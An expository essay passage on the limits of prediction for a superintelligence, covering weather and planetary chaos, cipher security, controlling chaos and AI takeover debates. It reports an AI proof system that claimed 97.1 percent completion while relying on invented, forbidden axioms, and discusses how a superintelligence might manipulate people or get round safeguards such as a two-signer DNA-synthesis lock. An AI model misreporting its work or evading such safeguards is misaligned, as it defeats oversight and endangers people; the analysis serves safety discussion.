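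The influence of such slow changes is easier to see in averages. Suppose that daily temperatures in some city vary around normal with a standard deviation of 4°C, and that El Niño makes the whole winter 1°C warmer. On any one day, the chance of above-normal temperatures rises only from 50 to 60 percent. If each spell of weather lasts about five days, a 90-day winter contains 18 of them, and their average has a standard deviation of only 4/√18, or 0.9°C. Nobody can say which days will be warm, but the chance that the winter as a whole will be warmer than normal is 86 percent.

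AI methods are improving forecasts for two weeks to two months ahead, when the starting state has lost most of its influence and slow changes are hard to detect. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict the slowly varying parts of the weather and ignore the fine detail. Its skill was comparable to the ECMWF ensemble's, and it did better on several measures in weeks five and six.

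*Long-Range Distillation* (2025) deals with a shortage of data, since forty years of records contain only a handful of strong El Niños. It used one AI model to generate over 10,000 years of artificial weather and trained another on it. The second model predicts weeks ahead in a single step, so errors don't build up over hundreds of steps. Once adapted to real conditions, it matched ECMWF's system for this range. But it can learn from the artificial years only those features of the climate that the first model had already captured.

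Unlike weather forecasts, climate projections estimate how the statistics of the weather, such as the average number of heatwaves per decade, would change if greenhouse gases or land use changed. Today's wind hardly affects these statistics. Anyone can predict that midsummer will be warmer than midwinter, because the sun is higher in the sky, and a rise in greenhouse gases is a similar outside influence.

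Climate projections are uncertain for other reasons. Nobody knows how much carbon dioxide people will emit, and models differ on how clouds respond to warming. Beucler and colleagues add that an AI can't learn from past observations alone how the climate will respond to conditions that have never occurred. Many weather models also fail when they run for long periods. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for a simulated year. Some became unstable, some drifted away from a realistic climate and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

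A superintelligence could improve climate projections more than daily forecasts, since better models of clouds and oceans would directly reduce the uncertainty. Chaos in the atmosphere doesn't limit predictions of long-term averages as much as it limits daily forecasts. The superintelligence would still have to guess how much greenhouse gas people will emit.

### The gain from far denser sensors

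The experiments suggest that a superintelligence could extend useful forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes by about four or five days, from nine or ten days to about two weeks. It would need a nearly perfect model and would have to reduce the error in the starting state by roughly 90 percent. If Judt's higher figure is right, the range might reach three weeks.

Some of the improvement might not need new instruments. Errors in large weather systems currently limit forecasts more than the butterfly effect does, and a superintelligence could reduce those errors by combining existing satellite, balloon and aircraft data better. Taking more measurements is slower, because cutting random errors to a tenth takes 100 times as many readings.

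Making the sensor network denser soon adds little to the forecast. In the series above, knowing every eddy down to 1 km gives a horizon of 13.4 days. Placing one sensor in every cubic kilometre of the lowest ten kilometres of the atmosphere would take about five billion sensors. Placing one in every cubic metre would take 5 × 10^18 and extend the forecast by about two hours. The sensors would also have to be extremely accurate, because a tiny percentage error in measuring a large storm can involve as much energy as missing a small eddy entirely, and it damages the forecast as much.

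These horizons apply only to the largest weather systems. By the same rule, a 10 km eddy turns over in under six hours, and even perfect knowledge of everything smaller would let us predict it only about 15 hours ahead. Mountains and coastlines can make local weather more predictable than this, because they force the air to behave in similar ways each time. But a superintelligence that correctly predicted a storm over northern Europe two weeks ahead still could not predict which towns its thunderstorms would hit.

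The estimate would be too low if small-scale errors affect large weather systems as weakly as Vonich and Hakim first suggested. Forecasts of broad weather patterns might then reach about a month, if someone could find the right starting state without knowing the outcome. To test this, a weather service could fix its starting states in advance and publish forecasts for the following month. If the forecasts stayed useful beyond three weeks, the physics-based estimates of the limit would be wrong.

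## The planets

The weather and the Solar System are both chaotic, so errors in predicting them grow exponentially. Weather forecasts fail within weeks, but astronomers can calculate the Earth's orbit tens of millions of years ahead, because the changes that magnify errors in the planets' orbits are extremely slow.

### How slow changes in the orbits produce chaos

A planet alone with the Sun would follow almost the same ellipse forever, but the pull of other planets gradually changes its orbit. The ellipse's long axis turns, its plane tilts one way and then another, and its eccentricity, a measure of how stretched it is, rises and falls. Eccentricity ranges from 0 for a circle to nearly 1 for a very elongated ellipse. These cycles last from tens of thousands to millions of years.

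In a resonance, two cycles keep in step, so small pulls add up instead of cancelling. The long axes of Earth's and Mars's orbits turn at slightly different rates, and this difference produces a cycle of about 2.4 million years, according to *Applying Astronomical Solutions and Milanković Forcing in the Earth Sciences* (2024). The planes of the two orbits also turn, at about 18.85 and 17.76 arcseconds a year. A full circle has 1,296,000 arcseconds, so the difference of 1.09 arcseconds a year produces a cycle of about 1.2 million years, half as long as the first.

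The two cycles can stay locked in this ratio or slip out of it. They are like a pendulum that swings almost to the top, where a slight push determines whether it falls back or goes over. For the orbits, the pushes come from other resonances. Each time the orbits come near the boundary between the locked and unlocked states, a tiny difference can determine which side they end up on, and the two possible futures then diverge. *Reduced solar quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids* (Zeebe and Kocken, 2025) describes a switch of this kind just over 40 million years ago.

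The French astronomer Jacques Laskar discovered in the 1980s that the planets' motions are chaotic. At the time, the only realistic calculation of all the planets' motions covered just 44 centuries. Laskar averaged out each planet's motion around the Sun and kept only the slow changes in its orbit. The resulting equations had 153,824 terms, but a computer could solve them in steps of 500 years instead of half a day. Laskar (2012) reports in *Is the Solar System stable?* that this let him calculate 200 million years of orbital changes in a few hours, and that the Lyapunov time was about five million years. Direct calculations confirmed the figure in 1992.

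Laskar's colleagues were sceptical at first. In *Michel Henon and the Stability of the Solar System* (Laskar, 2014), he recalls that a committee of astronomers considering him for promotion said that if the result were true, people would already know it, because Laplace had shown that the Solar System was stable.

### From 15 metres to 150 million kilometres

Laskar's rule of thumb is that an error in a planet's position grows tenfold every ten million years. If the error today is *d*₀, then after *T* million years it is

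*d* = *d*₀ × 10^(*T*/10).

| Time ahead | Error in the Earth's position |
|---|---|
| Today | 15 metres |
| 10 million years | 150 metres |
| 50 million years | 1,500 km |
| 80 million years | 1.5 million km |
| 100 million years | 150 million km |

The last figure equals the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so by then the forecast no longer shows where on its orbit the Earth will be. Reducing today's error from 15 metres to 15 millimetres would extend the forecast by only 30 million years. If astronomers knew the Earth's position to within the width of an atom, the forecast would last about 210 million years under the rule. The Sun has about five billion years left before it becomes a red giant, and over that time the error would grow by a factor of 10^500.

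Errors in the planetary forecast grow ten-billionfold before it fails, compared with about a hundred-millionfold in Heninger's pinball game. That is ten tenfold increases instead of about eight. The planetary forecast lasts so much longer mainly because each tenfold increase takes ten million years instead of a bounce or two.

### Why asteroids limit the forecast to 60 million years

Better measurements of the planets wouldn't achieve these gains, because asteroids disturb the planets' orbits. In *Strong chaos induced by close encounters with Ceres and Vesta* (2011), Laskar and his colleagues calculated the motion of the planets together with five of the largest asteroids. They ran the calculation twice, changing the planets' starting positions by about 1.5 metres and the asteroids' by about 15 metres between runs. Then they repeated both runs without the asteroids.

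The large asteroids sometimes pass close to one another and change each other's orbits, which makes their motion far more chaotic than that of the planets. Ceres has a Lyapunov time of 28,900 years and Vesta one of 14,282 years, so nobody can predict their motion for more than about 400,000 years. Knowing Vesta's position a million times more precisely would extend its forecast by about 200,000 years (14,282 × ln(10^6)).

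The encounters also change the planets' total orbital energy by a few parts in ten trillion, at unpredictable times, and the planets' own chaos then magnifies these changes. After ten million years, the difference between the two runs with asteroids was about ten times as large as the difference between the two without. By Laskar's rule, a tenfold larger error shortens the predictable period by ten million years. Consistent with this, the Earth's eccentricity in the calculations remained predictable for about 60 million years with the asteroids and nearly 70 million without them.

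Asteroids keep adding errors to predictions of the planets' motion, much as thunderstorms add errors to forecasts of large weather systems. A superintelligence could track every asteroid to the millimetre and still not know which ones would pass close to each other a million years later.

Computing time also limits present calculations. Zeebe and Kocken estimate that a 100-million-year run with 300 asteroids would take more than 100 days, so researchers usually include only a few. Some of the best calculations compensate for the missing asteroids by assuming that the Sun is slightly less flattened at the poles than measurements suggest. Zeebe and Kocken conclude that refining the starting positions is "futile" until the models represent the asteroids better. Faster computers would solve that problem, but they wouldn't make the close encounters predictable.

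The same equations describe the planets' past motion, which geologists can help check because changes in the Earth's orbit alter its climate and leave regular patterns in sediments. Zeebe and Kocken report that the best calculations agree with each other for the past 50 million years, and that rocks have confirmed one of them back to 58 million years ago. A superintelligence might read more of this history from the rocks, but it would have no such record to check its predictions of the future against.

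### Two and a half thousand futures for Mercury

In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau published 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years. They ran each on its own processor core of a new French supercomputer, which took about six months. The simulations used the full equations, including the Moon and general relativity. According to *Dynamic stability of the Solar System* (2015), the starting values for the size of Mercury's orbit were spaced 0.38 millimetres apart and differed by at most 95 centimetres. All these values were consistent with what astronomers knew.

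In about 99 percent of the simulations, the planets kept moving much as they do today. In the other 1 percent, Mercury's eccentricity rose far above its present 0.2. Above about 0.7, Mercury can reach Venus's orbit. Science News' *Solar system's future could be bumpy* describes one run in which Mercury and Venus collide 1.76 billion years from now, and three in which Mercury falls into the Sun. In another, Mars passes within 800 km of the Earth after 3.34 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau started 201 further simulations near that event. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them, and Venus hit the Earth in 18.

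Jupiter causes most of the instability. The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns at 5.58 arcseconds a year, and a cycle associated with Jupiter runs at 4.25. If Mercury's rate drifts down to Jupiter's, Jupiter's pulls add up and stretch Mercury's orbit. General relativity contributes 0.43 arcseconds a year to Mercury's rate, which keeps the two rates further apart. When Laskar left relativity out, the chance of a collision within five billion years rose from about 1 percent to 60 percent.

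Later work largely confirmed the 1 percent estimate. *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports 5,500 more simulations, run with a simpler model that left out the Moon. The results did not differ significantly from those of 2009 or from an independent set of 1,600 runs, and the paper combines all 9,601 runs. The chance of instability grows almost tenfold every two billion years.

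| Within the next | Chance that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable |
|---|---|
| 1 billion years | About 0.01 percent (extrapolated) |
| 3 billion years | About 0.1 percent |
| 5 billion years | About 1 percent |

One earlier set of simulations gave a significantly higher risk between 4 and 4.75 billion years, probably because its time steps were too long. Averaged equations like Laskar's also give roughly the right answer. In *Long-term instability of the inner Solar System* (2022), nearly all versions of these equations gave a risk within a factor of two of 1 percent, though the simplest version was far too stable.

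All these simulations treat the Solar System as isolated. *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (Kaib and Raymond, 2025) adds the stars that will pass near the Sun, about 19 every million years within about three light years. Most have almost no effect, but one close passage can disturb the giant planets, which then disturb the inner ones. Passing stars raise the odds of Mercury's orbit becoming unstable by 50 to 80 percent. They also give the Earth about a 0.2 percent chance of colliding with another planet or leaving the Solar System. Kaib and Raymond expect passing stars to be the most likely cause of any instability over the next 4 to 4.5 billion years, because a close passage could happen at any time, while the planets' own chaos usually takes billions of years to cause instability.

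### Predicting a path and predicting probabilities

After about 100 million years, the path in any simulation of Mercury is only one of many possible futures. A shift of a few centimetres in Mercury's starting position can determine whether it stays in orbit or leaves the Solar System. A single simulation in which Mercury survives for five billion years is therefore very weak evidence that it really will.

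Moving every planet's starting position by a few centimetres changes which simulations end in a collision but hardly changes the share in which Mercury survives. Laskar found that, over periods longer than 500 million years, the inner planets' eccentricities behave like random walks. The typical step size determines how often an eccentricity becomes high enough to risk a collision, and the exact starting point soon stops mattering.

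Probabilities depend much more on the laws and forces in the model, as the effects of relativity and passing stars show. A superintelligence that discovered an important missing influence might change the 1 percent estimate considerably. It could also reduce the statistical error by running more simulations. With 2,501 runs, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and reducing that to 0.02 points would take 100 times as many runs. Neither improvement would show whether the real Mercury belongs to the 1 percent of cases or the other 99 percent.

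Better methods can reduce the number of simulations needed. *Rare Event Sampling Improves Mercury Instability Statistics* (2021) describes one that concentrates computing on simulations that seem to be heading toward instability, then corrects the result for that bias. For instabilities two to three billion years ahead, it takes up to 100 times less computing than ordinary simulation. Mercury's eccentricity was a poor warning sign half a billion years in advance, and large variations in how closely its orbit approaches that of Venus were a better one.

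Researchers also have to judge faster programs by their statistics. *Mean-element Parareal* (2026) presents a method for calculating different periods of the Solar System's future at once on many processors. The planetary paths it produces can't match those of a conventional program beyond about 100 million years, even if both programs are sound. The paper therefore compares two groups of 16 simulations covering a billion years, and finds no significant difference in Mercury's highest eccentricity or in the rates of the slow cycles. Sixteen runs are too few to test the chance of a collision directly.

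Nobody can check the 1 percent by observation either, because there is only one Solar System to observe. Its best support is that independent programs with different assumptions give similar answers. A forecast can still be nearly certain when the exact path is unknown. For example, the Earth will almost certainly still be orbiting the Sun in 500 million years, although nobody can say where on its orbit it will be.

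### Machine-learned predictions of stability

Predicting stability helps astronomers work out the orbits of planets around other stars. Their measurements are often consistent with many different orbits, some of which would soon end in a collision. Astronomers are unlikely to have observed a system just before a collision, so they can reject those orbits. But simulating a system for a billion orbits of its innermost planet takes about seven hours on one processor, and a single system may have thousands of candidate orbits to test.

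Tamayo, Cranmer and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the long-term stability of compact multiplanet systems*, trained a program called SPOCK to replace most of this work. They simulated 113,543 systems of three closely spaced planets for up to a billion orbits and recorded which survived. SPOCK simulates only the first 10,000 orbits of a new system, measures ten quantities that reflect its chaos and resonances, and estimates the probability that the system will survive. This is up to 100,000 times faster than a full simulation.

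With the threshold set to misclassify 10 percent of unstable systems as stable, SPOCK correctly identified 85 percent of the stable systems in a deliberately difficult test, compared with 49 percent for a standard measure of chaos. On 25,000 more typical systems, SPOCK identified 94.2 percent of the stable ones.

A measure of chaos alone is a poor predictor of whether a planetary system will survive, because a chaotic system can last a very long time. GJ 876 has a Lyapunov time of only about seven years but is around a billion years old. Its planets' positions soon become unpredictable, but their orbits stay far enough apart to avoid collisions.

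SPOCK's successors have improved the method and made its predictions easier to understand. *SPOCK 2.0* (2025) corrects faulty training data and adjusts the length of the short simulation to each system, but runs about 15 percent slower. *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (Alford, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on the same 113,543 systems, then searches for short equations that reproduce its predictions of when a system will become unstable. The equations predict better than earlier formulas devised by people. They also work for systems with five planets, although the training systems had only three, but they overestimate the risk of instability near one of the main resonances.

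*Benchmarking Machine Learning for Chaotic Three-Body Dynamics in Astrophysics* (2026) tests predictions of both outcomes and paths. Given the starting conditions, the best learned model correctly classified 80.5 percent of systems as stable or unstable, compared with 61.9 percent for a standard formula. But its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.535. Every model accumulated errors when predicting the bodies' paths over 512 steps.

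Chaos also limits how well anyone can predict the outcome. Tamayo and colleagues simulated each training system a second time after changing its starting state by one part in 100 billion. Some systems survived in one run but not in the other. For systems that break up within a billion orbits, the break-up time typically varies by a factor of about 2.5 between such runs.

Current methods are far from that limit. In one test by Alford and colleagues on three-planet systems, their equations typically missed the time of instability by a factor of about 33, and the neural network missed it by a factor of 55. Most of this error comes from the methods, so a superintelligence could probably remove much of it without better telescopes. An error of a factor of about 2.5 would remain even if astronomers knew the starting state to one part in 100 billion.

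## Reaching the same ends without breaking the cipher or making the forecast

The limits described so far apply to someone who has only an encrypted message, or who watches a chaotic system without touching it. But a spy can look for mistakes in the software or trick the recipient, and an engineer can steer an unstable system instead of forecasting it.

### Flawed software around a sound cipher

Every encrypted message exists in readable form on at least two devices, the sender's and the receiver's. An attacker who gets into either one can read the message without breaking the cipher, even if the sender used a one-time pad. A cipher's security also depends on the software picking keys at random and keeping them secret, and widely used programs have failed at both.

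In 2006 a programmer working on Debian, a version of Linux, changed its copy of OpenSSL, a popular encryption library, and accidentally removed nearly all the randomness used to generate keys. This left only 32,768 possible keys for a given type of key and computer, few enough to guess. An RSA key that should have offered 112 bits of security offered about 15, and nobody noticed the error for almost two years. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of how subtle such errors can be.

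The other failure, Heartbleed, became public in 2014. A missing check in OpenSSL let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could include its private key. The keys were sound, so longer ones would not have helped.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen lists other ways around encryption that Edward Snowden's leak of NSA documents revealed. The agency tapped private cables between data centres, tampered with computers in the post and used legal orders to obtain keys. Branwen concludes that the difficulty of factoring is "often among the least of the factors determining the security of a system".

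AI systems are already good at finding mistakes in code. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries before it found any in the underlying mathematics. wolfSSL, which maintains one of those libraries (about two million lines of code), says the model's findings led to eight official vulnerability notices and a new release. The company was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with other AI models, which had not found these flaws.

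According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, one of the wolfSSL flaws could have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. It has since been fixed. The model also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, some of them from Anthropic, checked 1,752 findings it had rated serious. They judged 90.6 percent to be real flaws and confirmed 62.4 percent, about 1,100, as serious.

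Even perfect software can't protect a user who gives their password to an impostor. Criminals already rely on this kind of deception, and a superintelligence could try it on far more people at once.

### What verified software can close off

The same AI systems can help defenders find mistakes first. They can also help with formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification for every permitted input.

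*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from ML-KEM, which constantly needs remainders on division by 3329. Division is slow, so the program multiplies the number by 1,290,168, counts how many times 2^32 fits into the result, and subtracts 3329 that many times. For 5,000 the count is 1, which leaves 1,671. The proof shows that this gives the right remainder for every number below 6,658 and never causes an error. A tester could try all 6,658 numbers, but ML-KEM as a whole has far too many possible inputs to test.

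Ho and colleagues verified the versions of ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3 in SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, and found minor flaws in the process. Their project uses 237,000 lines of Lean to verify 16,700 lines of code. AI agents now write most of the proofs. Verifying one part of ML-KEM originally took about six months, but an agent can now add a whole new algorithm in about a week, plus a few days of human review.

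Sun and colleagues report an even larger saving. Their AI system verified an elliptic-curve library used by the messaging app Signal in 11.4 hours, for $467. The original developers had needed three people for five months, but unlike the AI system, they had no ready-made statements of what to prove.

An early version of that system reported 97.1 percent of the work as finished. An audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms the AI had invented, nearly all of them false, and that five others broke proofs elsewhere. Its instructions had forbidden both. Sun and colleagues then added automatic checks that reject such work, whatever the AI reports. People can use proofs from an AI they don't trust, as long as they control the statements it has to prove and the assumptions it may use.

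A proof can also leave out something important. Ho and colleagues assume that the compiler, the hardware and their translation of the official standards into Lean are correct. They don't prove that an attacker learns nothing from side channels, such as how long the program takes to run. Earlier projects closed some of these gaps. *Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F\** (2017) presents a library with proofs of side-channel resistance, and *The Last Mile* (2019) uses a verified compiler, which extends the guarantees to the machine instructions.

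*Pre-QED* (2026) points out that a proof about a library covers only the uses that the proof models. In one project it reviews, the proofs cover only the calls a particular test program makes, with inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reports errors in the unverified code around another library's verified core and in its specifications. Symbolic Software is in an open dispute with the library's maker, but both kinds of error are plausible in any large project.

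Verification could have prevented the Debian failure only if the specification had required the keys to be random. But if the specification is right and the hardware behaves as expected, a superintelligence can't find an error that the proof rules out. It would have to look for mistakes in the specification, the hardware or the unverified code, or deceive the software's users.

### Steering a chaotic system

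Chaotic motion passes close to many regular cycles, but it never settles into one because each is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed that small, well-timed changes to a single setting can hold the system in one of these cycles.

A simple model of an animal population shows how. Let *x* be this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible. Next year's population is

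*r* × *x* × (1 − *x*),

where *r* depends on how fast the animals breed. With *r* = 3.9 the population jumps about chaotically. If it were exactly 0.7436 it would stay there, because 3.9 × 0.7436 × 0.2564 is again 0.7436. But any small deviation grows 1.9-fold each year and changes sign, so a population slightly too high is followed by one that is too low by nearly twice as much.

Suppose a warden can change *r* by up to 0.05, for instance by putting out more or less food. Near the balance point, raising *r* by 0.01 raises next year's population by about 0.0019. If the population is too high by *e*, next year's will be too low by 1.9*e* unless the warden acts. The warden can cancel this by raising *r* by 10*e*.

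If the population is 0.748, it is 0.0044 too high, so the warden raises *r* by 0.044 for one year.

| Year | Population if *r* stays at 3.9 | Warden's setting of *r* | Population with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7480 | 3.944 | 0.7480 |
| 1 | 0.7351 | 3.898 | 0.7434 |
| 2 | 0.7594 | 3.900 | 0.7436 |
| 4 | 0.7987 | 3.900 | 0.7436 |
| 7 | 0.3129 | 3.900 | 0.7436 |

After the first two corrections the warden hardly has to do anything, yet without them the population would soon be jumping about again.

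The warden needs to predict only one year ahead. If the count is wrong by 0.001, next year's population misses the target by about 0.0019. The warden can then count again and make a new correction, so the errors never build up. A forecast based on a single count with the same error would be useless after about a dozen years. The warden doesn't need to know the equations either, because Ott and colleagues' method works from recorded data.

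But the warden has to count often, because a deviation of 0.001 would grow roughly 600-fold over ten years without a count. The warden must also act before the next breeding season and be able to adjust something that affects the population. Because *r* can change by only 0.05, the method works only when the population is within 0.005 of the balance point. The chaotic motion eventually brings it there, but in this model that typically takes about a hundred years.

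Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) shortened the wait by using the system's sensitivity to steer it towards the target. In the population model, changing *r* by 0.001 for one year alters the next population by about 0.0002, and after some 17 years that difference has typically grown to cover the whole range. A tiny change now can therefore lead to a very different population later, but to choose the right change, the warden must know the present population to better than 0.0002. Otherwise the error in the count grows as fast as the effect of the change and hides it. Steering far ahead with one small push takes as much precision as forecasting far ahead, so practical methods use repeated corrections.

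Caltech's *Controlling Chaos*, a set of course notes, adds that an engineer can choose between different regular cycles just by changing the pattern of small corrections. Physics Today's *controlling chaos* cites experiments on lasers, a chemical reaction and a metal ribbon in a magnetic field. It also cites an account of a NASA mission that used the sensitivity of spacecraft orbits to small changes. In the 1980s the agency sent an old solar-wind probe to a comet, using small engine burns and repeated passes by the Moon.

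Control can work even where forecasting fails, if the corrections are fast enough. Experimental fusion reactors hold a turbulent plasma in place by adjusting their magnets thousands of times a second, although nobody can forecast the turbulence in detail.

### Why the weather is harder to steer

The warden has to measure only one number and adjust one setting, and errors grow in only one direction. The atmosphere has millions of relevant numbers, errors can grow in a vast number of ways, and small gusts change within minutes. There is also no convenient setting that affects a whole storm.

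A push on the atmosphere must also be larger than the measurement errors, or nobody can tell which way to push. Suppose those errors are about one metre per second. Raising the wind from 10 to 11 metres per second in a layer of air one kilometre deep and 100 kilometres square takes about 1.3 × 10^14 joules, as much as a large power station produces in a day and a half. More precise measurements would allow smaller pushes, but new errors spread from small scales to larger ones, so someone would have to keep measuring and pushing. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but says that they would have to adjust their actions daily.

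Cloud seeding is much less ambitious than steering a storm. Aircraft or ground stations release particles, usually silver iodide, that help very cold droplets freeze and fall. In Idaho in 2017, radar showed lines of snow that matched the path of a seeding aircraft, so the method can work in suitable clouds. Its effect on total snowfall is harder to establish. A randomised trial over six winters in Wyoming found about 3 percent more snow from seeded storms, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

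The record for large storms is worse. From 1962 to 1983, the US government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them. Winds in Hurricane Debbie fell by about 30 percent after one seeding in 1969, but researchers later found that hurricanes often weaken like this on their own. They also contain too little supercooled water (water that stays liquid below freezing) for seeding to work.

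We can infer little from these trials about what a superintelligence could do, because none of them used rapid feedback to make many coordinated corrections. They do show that natural variation makes it hard to learn from experiments on the weather. A superintelligence would face the same problem, since it would have only one atmosphere to experiment on.

A government can reduce storm damage without steering storms or knowing when the next hurricane will arrive. It can strengthen buildings, or stop subsidising insurance for houses on exposed coasts.

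### Does a limit on prediction limit power?

Heninger and Johnson question the assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at almost everything. AI Impacts, the research group behind their work, illustrates this with three games. Most people learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so greater intelligence doesn't help. In chess, computers have been better than any person for decades. In pinball, no player, however intelligent, can plan more than a few bounces ahead.

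In some stories, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, which starts a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. AI Impacts argues that chaos rules out such a plan, because no intelligence could predict every link in the chain, but adds that few people's fears about AI depend on stories like this.

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that intelligence helps most with short-term tasks, where detailed prediction is possible, and that long-term success depends more on rules of thumb. They conclude that people assisted by specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence that had long-term goals of its own. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives.

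AI Impacts doubts the conclusion. Finding good rules of thumb is difficult, and chief executives may score lower because companies also choose them for other qualities, such as charisma. AI Impacts thinks the argument shows that the advantage may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero. The data also cover only the range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside it.

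The main reply to both arguments is that a capable planner avoids depending on things it can't predict. One comment on Heninger and Johnson's essay suggests asking a superintelligence for plans that work without such predictions. A mountaineer can't know the weather on a pass a month ahead, but can pack a tent and wait below the pass for a clear day. This plan works in most weather, and the mountaineer decides when to cross at a point when a short forecast is enough.

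Critics add that the argument from chaos would apply equally to people. Humans live in the same unpredictable world, yet they have landed on the Moon and wiped out many other species. Showing that a superintelligence would gain little requires showing that people have already found most of what is predictable. The evidence for that differs between fields. Day-to-day weather forecasts seem to be within about five days of their limit. But researchers took nearly two decades to notice a simple and much better way to learn the Lorenz equations from data, and reviewers missed the symmetry that broke HAWK.

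Branwen replies similarly to the argument that computational hardness will keep AI weak. That argument assumes that most important tasks are hard in the sense of complexity theory, that the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and that this small advantage has small consequences.

Branwen disputes each step. Hardness results usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, but a good approximation is often enough. Researchers have found a round trip through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that is at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible route. Small advantages can also add up. By the usual rating formula, ignoring draws, the best chess program of 2016 would have won about 94 percent of its games against the strongest human player in history, and about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

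Small advantages can add up even when each event is almost random. An agent that predicted such events correctly 52 percent of the time would have little advantage in a single even-money bet, but after 10,000 independent bets it would have a more than 99.99 percent chance of being ahead.

Branwen also quotes Aaronson, who points out that a difference between P and NP would limit people as much as machines. To defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us". They wouldn't have to solve every hard problem efficiently.

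These replies are convincing where a partly right answer is useful, as in trade, engineering or war. They don't apply to an attack on a sound cipher, where a nearly right key is useless and a million times more computing power lets the attacker search keys only 20 bits longer. Whether a limit matters depends on what the superintelligence is trying to do.

| Aim | What it takes | Is it ruled out? |
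|---|---|---|
| Name the town a thunderstorm will hit in a month | A detailed long-range forecast | Yes, by chaos |
| Cause a distant event with one remark | Predicting every link in a long chain | Yes, by chaos |
| Read an AES message from the ciphertext alone | A break of the full cipher | Only if no such attack exists |
| Read it through a flaw in the phone's software | Finding a flaw before the defenders repair it | No |
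| Outperform human rivals in business or war | Better decisions on average | No |

### Predicting and persuading people

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain would make people harder to manipulate. According to AI Impacts, errors in a model of chaotic neurons typically grow by a factor of about 2.7 in less than a second. Even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the original, so an AI couldn't reliably test its arguments on the copy first.

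But a persuader doesn't need to forecast a person's thoughts in detail. People persuade and deceive each other without any model of neurons, by watching each other's reactions and adjusting what they say. The warden controls the animal population in the same way. AI Impacts proposes studying the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, to see how low the limit on persuasion might be, but had not done so when it published the proposal.

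The need for feedback also gives people a defence. Another comment on Heninger and Johnson's essay argues that if an AI must constantly correct its approach to keep control of someone, that person will gradually escape its influence after breaking off contact. Unlike a storm, a government that notices interference can also act against it. Both defences are weaker if people depend on the AI every day or don't realise it is steering them.

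Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos could make human-level AI harder to build, because a computer might have to simulate the brain in extreme detail. But the AI systems that found the attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES don't simulate a brain, so the difficulty of simulating one is now weak evidence about how capable AI can become.

### Barriers made from hard problems

The essay *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, published by the investment firm Pebblebed, treats computational limits as a source of safety. It argues that people should build barriers around AI from problems that no program can solve efficiently, as cryptographers do with ciphers. It adds that natural hard problems will constrain a superintelligence even if nobody builds such barriers.

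The proposal assumes that P differs from NP, which the essay says is unproved. Such a barrier would also need a one-way function, as a cipher does. The essay cites the strength of complexity theory as the reason for confidence in those assumptions, but most specialists had also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis before AI systems apparently refuted it.

Natural hard problems are also a poor barrier because a barrier works only if a nearly right answer is useless. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route, and an AI designing a better engine wouldn't need the best possible one.

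A safeguard must also block every route to the goal. Suppose a laboratory's DNA synthesiser accepts only orders that two staff members have digitally signed. If the signatures are built from a hash function, a superintelligence probably could not forge them.

But it might persuade the two people to sign, exploit a fault in the program that checks signatures, or place the order with a laboratory that has no such lock. Formal verification would help against such a fault. The signers would also need a way to judge what they are signing, and every laboratory would need the same lock.
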